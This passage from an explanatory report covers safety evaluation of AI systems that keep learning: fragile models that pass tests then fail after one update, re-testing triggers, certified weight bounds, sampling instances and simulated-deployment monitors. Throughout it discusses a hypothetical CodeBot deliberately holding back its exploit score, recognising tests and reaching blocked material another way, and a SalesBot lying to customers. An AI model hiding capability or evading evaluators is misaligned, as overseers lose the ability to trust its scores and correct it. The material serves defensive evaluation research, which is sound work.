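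| Weights before | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 10 |
| Output before | x | x |
| Weights after | 1.01 and 1.01 | 0.2 and 10.001 |
| Output after | about 1.02x | about 2x |

Before the update, the two versions gave the same answer to every question. Afterwards, one has hardly changed and the other gives answers twice as large. The proof applies the same idea to matrices, changing the last two layers of a network while keeping their product the same. It shows that, for any chosen forbidden answer, some change of this kind makes the network give that answer after the training step.

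The proof assumes a squared-error loss and a single step that changes only those two layers. It also assumes that the model makes some error on V, since otherwise there is nothing to learn, and that the training examples and the forbidden input overlap in the network's internal representation without lining up exactly. Bakman and colleagues expect the result to extend to other common losses. Because the rewriting depends on V, the theorem shows only that some fragile model exists for each dataset, not that one model would fail after every possible update.

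Larger networks can hide more forbidden answers. In a summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues state that a network with a hidden layer of width h can hide up to h − 1 of them, all of which appear after the same step.

They also deliberately built fragile language models and compared them with ordinary ones. The table shows scores between 0 and 1 for Llama-3.2-3B, before and after one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

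| Test | Ordinary model | Fragile model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe answers to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 0.975 → 0.973 | 0.954 → 0.085 |
| Correct answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.588 → 0.582 | 0.549 → 0.062 |
| Recall of private facts it should have forgotten | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 1.000 |

The effect depended on the update. The fragile model's AdvBench score fell to 0.223 after a step on Dolly, a different set of instructions, but was still 0.923 after a step on school maths problems. With a step size ten times smaller, the researchers couldn't produce a model that passed first and failed afterwards. The summary is therefore too broad in describing the failure as persisting across step sizes and hundreds of updates.

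These experiments show that such a failure is possible, but not that it is common. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether it arises in normal training, and their ordinary Llama model barely changed after the same update. Their fragile language models also didn't behave exactly like the ordinary ones, so a long enough test before the update might have exposed them. But re-testing the fragile models after the update would have exposed them immediately.

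### A changing system as a series of fixed ones

Periodic re-testing treats a system that keeps learning as a series of frozen snapshots, with evaluators testing a new one whenever the system has changed enough to need it. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it ideal but infeasible to test after every learning step, because updates are too frequent and differ between users. For robots and other embodied agents, *Physical AI* calls for version control and regression testing (checking that old abilities still work) whenever learning changes a model's parameters.

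The developer can hold new learning back until it passes or let customers use it straight away. Holding it back makes each update resemble an ordinary release, and customers have to wait for improvements. With immediate use, a dangerous change reaches customers before anyone tests for it. If evaluators test every T days and each test independently has a chance d of detecting the change, customers use the changed system for an average of

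T · (1/d − 1/2) days.

A monthly test that detects a change half the time takes an average of 45 days to detect it after it occurs. Detection would take longer if each test repeated the same questions and so missed the same things.

Evaluators also need a rule for when to test. The table compares three possible triggers.

| Trigger | Advantage | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | Easy to plan and for outsiders to check | A busy system may change more in a day than an idle one does in a year |
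| Number of updates | Follows how often the system has had a chance to learn | An update about naming conventions counts as much as one about exploits |
| Distance from the tested snapshot | Responds to change itself | A small change in the weights or notes can have a large effect |

Testing on a fixed schedule suits a product with few updates. At Cursor's fastest pace of one version every five hours, a monthly test would examine one version in 144. Testing after a set number of updates avoids this problem but ignores what the updates contain. The distance a model has moved is the most informative trigger if evaluators combine several measures of it. Distance can't be the only trigger, however, because the fragile Llama model went from safe to unsafe in one step.

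It makes sense to use all three triggers. CodeBot's developer might re-test after 30 days, 1,000 updates or a 5-point rise in debugging skill, whichever comes first. New tools or a new group of customers should also prompt a test, because they can change what CodeBot can do even if it learns nothing. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when a monitor finds that a system has become hard to predict. A developer could connect the re-test triggers to the same circuit-breakers, so that learning pauses and resumes only after the system passes.

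Full capability tests are too expensive to run this often, so evaluators need cheaper tests to decide when to run them. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model treats equivalent inputs alike. For example, CodeBot should give the same verdict on a request after someone renames the variables in the code. This requires no answer key, which helps when the right answers change over time. Her example is a self-driving car that should obey traffic laws equally by day and night, even after the laws change. A model that behaves consistently can still be dangerous, so these tests can't replace a test of exploit skill.

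The monitors around the system also need re-testing, because developers calibrate filters and reasoning monitors on the version they release. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that such a monitor may later raise alarms about inputs the system has learned to handle well, or miss new kinds of failure.

### Mathematical limits on updates

Developers could re-test less if they could prove that certain updates are safe. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, describe a way to do this by looking at the weights, which black-box tests can't see. They search for a region T around the current weights in which every possible model meets a chosen standard:

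E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

Here φ scores how badly a model with weights θ′ does on input x with correct answer y, E is the average over a fixed kind of data, and δ is the worst average the developer will accept. In the simplest version, T is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. The method computes the range of outputs that weights in the box could produce, using at most about four times the computation of a normal run of the model. If an update would move a weight outside its limits, the software moves it back to the nearest limit. The guarantee then holds whatever data or training method produced the update.

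In the toy example, suppose the output must never exceed 1.1 times the input. Both weights can then rise by about 0.049 in version A, but only by about 0.010 in version B. The update moved version A's weights by 0.01, which is within its box. It moved version B's first weight by 0.1, which the method would have cut back. So the two versions get very different boxes even though they give the same answer to every question.

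Because the developer can only test a sample of the data, the guarantee needs a safety margin. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the worst average error in the sample must be at most

δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N),

where N is the number of examples and β the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 examples and β at 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, the developer would have to find at most 6.1% anywhere in the box.

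Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on a small image classifier, on the last layer of a larger one, and on single layers that classified text using the fixed outputs of language models. The method gave useful guarantees for earlier tasks and often learned new tasks about as well as methods with no guarantee. They did not certify updates throughout a large language model. The calculated ranges become less precise as a network gets deeper and wider, and the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change.

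The guarantee also covers only the property the developer chose, and it doesn't cover performance on new tasks. If the method scaled up to CodeBot, it could certify that CodeBot keeps refusing malware requests like those in the sample, but CodeBot could still get better at exploits. The developer could instead certify that CodeBot's exploit score stays below 40% throughout the box, but this would limit only its measured score, and CodeBot might be withholding part of its skill. New notes and tools can also change what CodeBot does without changing its weights.

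### How many instances to test

When each customer's CodeBot learns separately, evaluators can re-test only a sample. Let p be the share of instances that have become dangerous. If the evaluators pick n instances at random and the test never misses a dangerous one, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table shows how many instances they must test for a 95% chance.

| Share of dangerous instances | Instances to test |
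| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If 0.1% of instances are dangerous, the test with 200 practice programs would require about 600,000 attempts across 3,000 instances. If the test catches a dangerous instance only half the time, the evaluators need to test twice as many instances. Even if they test 3,000 out of a million instances and find no dangerous ones, about 1,000 could remain.

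False alarms add more work. If the test wrongly flags 1% of harmless instances, a sample of 3,000 produces about 30 false alarms alongside roughly three real cases. Someone has to investigate every flagged instance, perhaps with the task-specific training described earlier, which can also make honest models look suspicious.

Evaluators can run fewer tests by looking where dangerous learning is most likely. Suppose 5% of CodeBot's customers do security work and 90% of the dangerous instances belong to them. Dangerous instances then make up 1.8% of that group, and 165 tests are enough for a 95% chance of finding one. Evaluators still need to test a random sample of the other customers' instances, because the guess about which customers have the dangerous ones may be wrong. Once evaluators find one dangerous instance, they can look for others among instances that learned from similar sessions.

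Tests spread over a year can miss a late change even if the total is large, because instances keep learning after they are tested. Testing 250 instances a month adds up to 3,000 over the year. But if the share of dangerous instances rose from zero to 0.1% in November, only the 500 tests in the last two months could detect the change, and the chance of finding at least one dangerous instance would be about 39%.

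### What a series of scores can reveal

Repeated tests can show whether a dangerous skill has stopped improving while related skills keep improving. In an invented example, CodeBot's refusals don't affect the scores.

| Score | March | May | July | September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debugging | 50% | 57% | 64% | 70% |
| Explaining known flaws | 40% | 47% | 55% | 61% |
| Writing exploits | 30% | 35% | 33% | 32% |

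To judge whether this is strange, evaluators need to know how these skills normally change together. If a 10-point gain in debugging usually comes with a 7-point gain in exploits, they would expect an exploit score of 44% in September, 12 points above the actual result. A gap that large warrants a serious investigation if such predictions are usually off by about four points, but means very little if they are often off by ten.

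A flat score can also have an innocent cause. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe unbalanced specialisation, in which a system improves in one area at the expense of others. CodeBot may have spent the summer on ordinary debugging and never practised exploits. To help separate these explanations, evaluators could check whether the exploit score stopped rising when security customers left or when restrictions on high scorers first appeared in CodeBot's notes. If it stopped when the restrictions appeared, they should reverse or remove those notes in a copy of CodeBot and test again.

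This kind of evidence is weaker against a model that can aim for a chosen score, as van der Weij and colleagues showed models can. CodeBot could let its exploit score rise by two points a month, instead of holding it at 32%, while its real skill rose by five. The score history would look normal. To do this well, CodeBot would need some idea of what evaluators expect, which is a good reason to keep past scores and forecasts out of its notes and training data.

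Evaluators can make it harder for a system to aim for a particular score by changing the test's difficulty without announcing it. Suppose the March version breaks into 50% of an easy set of programs and 10% of a hard set. If September's CodeBot scores 32% on both, it is probably aiming for that score. A more careful system could break into only the programs that the March version would have broken into. The models that van der Weij and colleagues tested did this poorly, but newer ones may be better at it. An abnormal score history is therefore much stronger evidence that a system is controlling its score than a normal one is that it isn't.

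### Keeping tests out of the learning stream

Re-testing makes the overfitting that Chan warns about more likely, because the system may learn from the tests. CodeBot might save a note about a practice program it failed, or train on a session in which an evaluator approved of its refusal. It would then do better on the next test for reasons unrelated to its work for customers.

The simplest protection is to test a copy with learning switched off and delete it afterwards. Each test question should start in a new session, since a system with fixed weights and read-only notes can still learn from its context. The evaluators should also keep transcripts and scores out of shared memory, training data and any files CodeBot can open. If they test a live instance to see it in its usual surroundings, they need to label those sessions and remove them before the next update.

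If developers use the results to decide which updates to keep, they can still end up selecting for whatever passes the test, as with SalesBot. Evaluators can reduce this effect by replacing questions regularly and keeping a reserved set that never influences these decisions. If CodeBot improves on the regular questions but not on the reserved ones, it has probably adapted to the test.

A model may also recognise a test it has never seen. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a scenario in which CodeBot learns to do this, but gives no experiment to support it. Some evidence comes from models with fixed weights. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could probably recognise some of its sabotage tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) considers the extreme case of a system that changes its behaviour once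 it has been certified, and concludes that using a different statistical test can't by itself limit what the system does afterwards.

Re-testing gives a learning system more opportunities to learn how tests differ from ordinary work. CodeBot could spot the tests if they always arrive on the first of the month, use the same 200 programs and never include a customer's follow-up question. Evaluators can vary the timing and build new tests from real customer sessions, with permission. They can also mix test questions with old sessions and ask a copy of the system to tell them apart. Doing much better than chance shows that the copy can recognise the tests, but doing no better is only weak evidence that it can't, because it could hide the ability by guessing at random.

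### What frameworks and laws require

The rules in force rely heavily on documents that developers write themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the main requirements. A developer can show that it complies with the European Union's AI Act by signing the code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. It remains unclear what counts as a violation, so a promise to re-test every month may create a stronger duty under the Californian law than a promise to re-test "as appropriate".

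Many promises are closer to the second kind. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken partly from aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues want frameworks to include checks throughout a model's life that its safeguards still work, because attackers find new methods even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

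Some of these rules also fit learning systems badly. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that the AI Act and SB 53 cover some models based on the computing power used to train them. Both training compute and audits before release become poorer guides to capability if a model can learn dangerous skills from its users. His example is a model that gradually becomes better at helping with biological weapons through work in a drug company or a university laboratory.

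Medical regulators already deal with products that change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite guidelines from the US Food and Drug Administration that permit planned updates to a model if the developer can show in advance that the updates are safe. Showing this is easier for a device with one narrow purpose than for CodeBot, whose future tasks nobody can list. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests monitoring general-purpose models after release, but adds that much depends on how developers implement continual learning.

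Wilf-Townsend expects regulators to face pressure either to examine individual instances or to restrict how developers let their models change. He points out that users would control more of what a model becomes but know much less than its developer about how to test it. Making users responsible for re-testing would therefore often give the job to people who can't do it. Leaving re-testing to the developer creates a privacy problem, because the snapshot of a personal assistant may contain much of what its user has told it.

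## Simulating deployment before release and forecasting change

Re-testing finds a dangerous change only after it has happened. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose looking for such changes before release by running copies of a system in long simulated deployments.

Evaluators would build a "trajectory elicitation sandbox" in which many copies of the model work through sessions in parallel. Each copy would learn from its sessions as the deployed product would, by saving notes, updating its weights, or both. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning, measure each copy's capabilities and propensities, and then resume learning. The series of measurements for each copy would show how it changes over time.

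The trajectories can be used to map which combinations of capabilities and propensities the system can reach, and how likely it is to reach them. They can also be used to train a predictive monitor, a model that forecasts how a deployed instance will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the map to matter most for ordinary use, where the main question is how often normal work leads to a bad combination. They expect the monitor to matter most against attackers, because it could detect a suspicious sequence of inputs in time to intervene.

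### Three ways to generate experience

Evaluators can write a system's experience in advance, give many copies of the system the same history, then change one part of it and see what difference that makes. They can also write a history designed to push the system towards harm. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) uses 1,800 scripted task sequences, built partly from public trading data, to test whether an agent applies old lessons to new cases, keeps them when other lessons interfere, and drops them when the rules reverse.

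*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used prepared sequences to study a personal assistant that could rewrite its own instructions, memory procedures or tools. The assistant first did ordinary tasks with a fictional user's emails, calendar and finances. The researchers then switched learning off and gave it tasks in which it might do something unsafe, such as telling an employer more than necessary. They gave the same tasks to a second assistant that had not learned.

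In the final sequences, learning raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%. The assistants that had learned failed 43.9% of the safety tests and the others failed none, but the researchers had searched for tests with exactly this pattern. Across every version of the tests they tried, which is a fairer comparison, the assistants that had learned failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the others failed 833 (24%). In one case, an assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked.

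Simulated users reveal feedback loops because, unlike a script, they can react to what the system does. If CodeBot gives unusually full answers about software flaws, simulated security researchers may bring it harder problems, and it will learn more from those. The results depend on how realistic the users are. If a simulated customer never checks whether the headphones are waterproof, SalesBot's lie that they are will look more profitable than it is.

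The third option lets the system choose what to do next. For example, CodeBot might have a free hour and access to a library of old bug reports. If it keeps returning to reports about break-ins, it may soon learn skills that its assigned work would not have taught it. Its choices can also be evidence of its goals, especially if it finds another way to get the reports when an evaluator closes the library. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a system may explore differently once it recognises that it is being evaluated.

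### One simulated history

Suppose evaluators run 400 copies of CodeBot for 200 sessions each and test them every 50 sessions. The table shows invented results for one copy.

| Session | Work since the last test | Debugging | Exploits | Malware requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 50% | 30% | 98% |
| 50 | Websites | 54% | 31% | 98% |
| 100 | Payment software | 59% | 34% | 97% |
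| 150 | Authorised security work | 62% | 41% | 93% |
| 200 | Authorised security work | 65% | 52% | 88% |

Each training example for the monitor combines a copy's state at one test, the sessions that followed, and the scores at a later test. One example from this copy contains its notes and weights at session 100, the next 100 sessions, and the final scores of 65%, 52% and 88%. Five tests give ten pairs of an earlier and a later test, so 400 copies give 4,000 examples. The ten examples from one copy overlap heavily, so the evaluators should check the monitor on copies it never trained on.

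After release, a customer's CodeBot reaches session 100 in a similar state and is about to start a security project. The evaluators want a warning if its exploit score is likely to pass 50%. The monitor returns this forecast:

| Sessions ahead | Expected exploit score | Typical error | Chance of passing 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 41% | 4 points | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 6 points | 31% |

The developer could let CodeBot continue and schedule a full test after 50 more sessions. This is sensible only if the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the score passes the threshold in about 31% of the cases where the monitor gives a 31% chance.

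The forecast also assumes that the security project goes ahead. If there is only a 50% chance of that, and other work carries a 1% risk, the overall chance falls to 16%. Longer forecasts are harder because CodeBot's answers affect what the customer asks next, so the monitor has to predict both the answers and the questions.

### What researchers have built so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full version of this test, though a developer could have built one privately. Pacchiardi and colleagues' paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence from evaluations that continue after an agent resumes learning.

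Pacchiardi and colleagues give one example of a predictive monitor, for learning within a single session. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues filled a model's context with examples of someone answering yes-or-no questions in character, for instance as a psychopath. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in that character. They also used activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activations towards or away from the character.

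Their formula treats each example as evidence about which character the model should play:

log(p / (1 − p)) = am + b + γN¹⁻ᵅ.

Here p is the chance that the model answers in character, N the number of examples and m the strength of the steering. The researchers fit the other four numbers to data: a is the effect of steering, b the model's initial leaning, γ the weight of the evidence, and α how quickly extra examples lose their value. With no steering, b = −4, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the chance rises slowly as examples are added, then quickly, then levels off. It is about 8% after 4 examples, 50% after 25 and 98% after 100.

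On data not used to fit the formula, the predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the character to become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, five characters and at most 128 examples.

The fit is impressive, but the problem was much simpler. Bigelow and colleagues held out some steering strengths and predicted behaviour at those strengths, so they did not use early behaviour to forecast later behaviour. All their examples pointed in the same direction, while a customer's sessions would teach CodeBot many different things. Their model had no lasting memory, and its weights never changed. The formula describes a propensity rather than a skill, and it fits average behaviour better than individual answers.

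Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) came closest to the sandbox itself in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They gave AI office assistants streams of routine work from a simulated medical practice and a university registrar's office, about 4,000 interactions each. After every 200 interactions, they gave each assistant the same 40 requests, using a read-only copy of its memory. They counted a violation only if the assistant answered safely without the memory.

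Violation rates generally rose as memory grew. They reached roughly 30–50% with designs that searched widely through old records, but often stayed at 10–20% with a design that favoured recent records. The researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot, so these figures are a poor guide to how often violations would happen in normal use.

The control without memory was essential. When the researchers used real emails from the energy company Enron, violations also rose for an assistant with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. A simulated deployment of CodeBot would need a frozen copy doing the same work as a control.

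Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that reads a request and the memories retrieved for it, then predicts whether the reply will be a violation. It caught 97.0% of violations in the medical data and 98.4% in the registrar's, but judging by the published scores, around half of its alarms were false. It predicts only the next reply, whereas the proposed monitor would have to forecast a set of capabilities and propensities weeks ahead. *DriftGuard* (2026) has a similarly short range. It reruns an agent's task with one retrieved memory changed, and uses the results to train an estimator that flags risky memories before each action.

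Other methods forecast further ahead, but for different systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a model that predicts reward hacking during training from signs such as falling output diversity, with an AUROC of 0.82. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) predicts how consistently a reasoning model would behave if someone ran it again, without needing dozens or hundreds of new runs, but the reasoning model doesn't learn between runs.

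### Small differences that grow

A forecast is possible only if systems that start out nearly the same remain similar for a while. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If two copies start a distance d₀ apart, their distance after t sessions is roughly

d₀ · e^(λt),

where a positive λ, called a Lyapunov exponent, means chaos. If D is the largest error the evaluators can accept, a forecast is useful for about

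T = ln(D/d₀) / λ

sessions. Suppose they can measure CodeBot's exploit skill to within 0.1 points, can accept an error of 10 points, and differences double every 20 sessions. Their forecasts are useful for about 133 sessions. Measuring the skill ten times more precisely would add only 66.

Weather forecasters face the same limit even though they know the equations well. Pacchiardi and colleagues find it plausible that learning systems face it too, because models combine words, manage memories and update weights in highly non-linear ways. Random variation in a system's answers doesn't remove the problem. The system's surroundings could make it more or less stable, and even very simple learning programs can become chaotic when they interact.

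They argue from analogy, and existing experiments provide little evidence of how serious the problem is. A sudden change isn't necessarily chaotic, since Bigelow and colleagues could predict when their model would switch. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the order of the stored interactions, violations still rose with memory for several designs, although the rate for one design dropped substantially. This suggests average behaviour may depend more on what a system has experienced than on the exact order, though individual instances could still diverge.

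### More than one stable end state

A system may also settle into any of several stable patterns, called attractors, depending on where it starts. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare this to a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores several patterns and moves towards one of them from any starting point. Someone who watches the network reach one pattern learns nothing about the others.

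A toy version of CodeBot's memory behaves in the same way. Suppose a share x of its notes favours agreeing to risky requests and the rest favour refusing. Each month CodeBot replaces all its notes, and each new note follows the majority of three old ones picked at random. The new share is then

3x² − 2x³.

If x starts at 45%, it falls to about 2% after seven months, but if it starts at 55%, it rises to about 98%. Evaluators who started every copy at 45% would only see CodeBot become safer, however many copies they ran.

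One example is enough to prove that either obstacle exists. For a dangerous pattern, the example is a single copy of the model that settles into it. For chaos, it is two nearly identical copies whose difference grows exponentially. Evaluators must hold random choices fixed across the two copies so that they don't mistake the effects of chance for sensitivity to small initial differences. A simulation can't prove that neither obstacle exists, because it covers only some of the model's possible states and the proof would require knowing what happens from all of them.

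Repeated trials still provide useful evidence. If 1,000 simulated histories all end safely, the evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of histories drawn in the same way would end badly. But real customers may differ from the simulated ones, and attackers will look for the rare histories that end badly. Once an attacker has pushed the toy CodeBot from 45% to 55%, it will continue towards 98% by itself.

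### Designing systems that are easier to forecast

Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to use experiments on today's systems to choose learning methods that avoid these obstacles. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings two copies of a model closer together whenever they have the same experience. If each update reduces their difference by 10%, a gap of 10 points shrinks to about 1.2 after 20 updates. However, the effects of early lessons also fade unless later experience repeats them.

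Developers can also adjust what a system seeks out. A curious system reaches states that evaluators might otherwise miss, but it is more sensitive to small differences. If the system instead prefers to avoid surprise, it is steadier but could get stuck in a bad pattern.

Gated adaptation stops a system from learning further than the monitor can reliably forecast. In the CodeBot example, the developer might allow 100 sessions of learning and then require a new test. But gates can be too strict. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) notes that a gate rejecting every update lets no harmful ones through, but the system also learns nothing. It recommends also measuring how many useful updates get through. Pacchiardi and colleagues would combine gates with the circuit-breakers described earlier. They acknowledge that these measures are voluntary and that market pressure won't persuade every developer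 to adopt them.

They also respond to several opposing views. One is that no general-purpose learning system may be able to avoid chaos and multiple end states. They accept this possibility and answer that only experiments can settle it. That is reasonable, but if the sceptics are right, long-range monitors will fail, and the experiments will mainly show how short reliable forecasts have to be.

Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep output filters for things that learning doesn't affect, such as toxic language, but expect them to miss new skills or catch them too late. They argue that current red teaming, though it explores what a model could do, makes no use of information about an instance's likely future experience. They also argue against borrowing methods from older research on machines that learn one task at a time, because those methods rely on a full test after every step, which, as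 noted earlier, isn't feasible here.

Another objection to the proposal is that users already build agents that no developer could test in advance. The proposal's proponents see no conflict, since many of those agents also learn.

### Months of realistic memory

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a practical problem, which it credits to Alex Mallen. Developers may be able to generate a memory as large as one from real use, but reproducing its chains of cause and effect is much harder. For example, CodeBot might find a fault in a payment program in June, which helps it fix an outage in July. The grateful customer gives it more access in August, and in September it notes which approvals it can skip. A language model asked to write 500 plausible notes is unlikely to produce a chain like this.

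A sandbox partly solves the problem, because each copy builds its memory from its own actions. But running one takes a lot of computing. The 400 copies of CodeBot need 80,000 sessions, and testing each copy five times on 200 practice programs adds 400,000 attempts. Simulated customers also don't run real businesses, where a mistake can come to light three months later. Records such as the Enron emails contain real chains of events, but those events can't change in response to what the system does.

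Current tests are much shorter than a long deployment. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026), for example, uses sequences of 100 to 150 tasks. The post on safety and alignment expresses cautious optimism that tests without a realistic history will be good enough for systems that store what they learn as text and can't change very much.

### A system that holds back in the simulation

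The monitor learns from measured scores, which can be lower than a system's true capability. Suppose the copies of CodeBot learn to write exploits during simulated security work, and their true capability rises to 60%, but they keep their test scores near 32%. The monitor will estimate that security work hardly affects this skill and forecast about 32% for customers' instances, probably with high confidence because the scores varied so little.

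Checking the monitor on other simulated copies won't reveal the error if those copies also held back on the tests. The monitor could be perfectly calibrated for test scores and still be wrong about capability by 28 points.

Evaluators can correct some of the monitor's training data by training a sample of the saved copies directly on exploit tasks, with the release version as a control. If this reveals hidden skill in copies from session 200 but not in those from session 50, the evaluators can raise the later copies' scores before they train the monitor. After release, they can also compare the monitor's forecasts with CodeBot's results on real, authorised security jobs.

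Neither check fully covers a system that recognises the simulation and deliberately learns less there. Evaluators might find this out only when customers' instances learn more. But if even one copy reaches 60% on new programs, the evaluators know that this way of learning can produce that level of skill.
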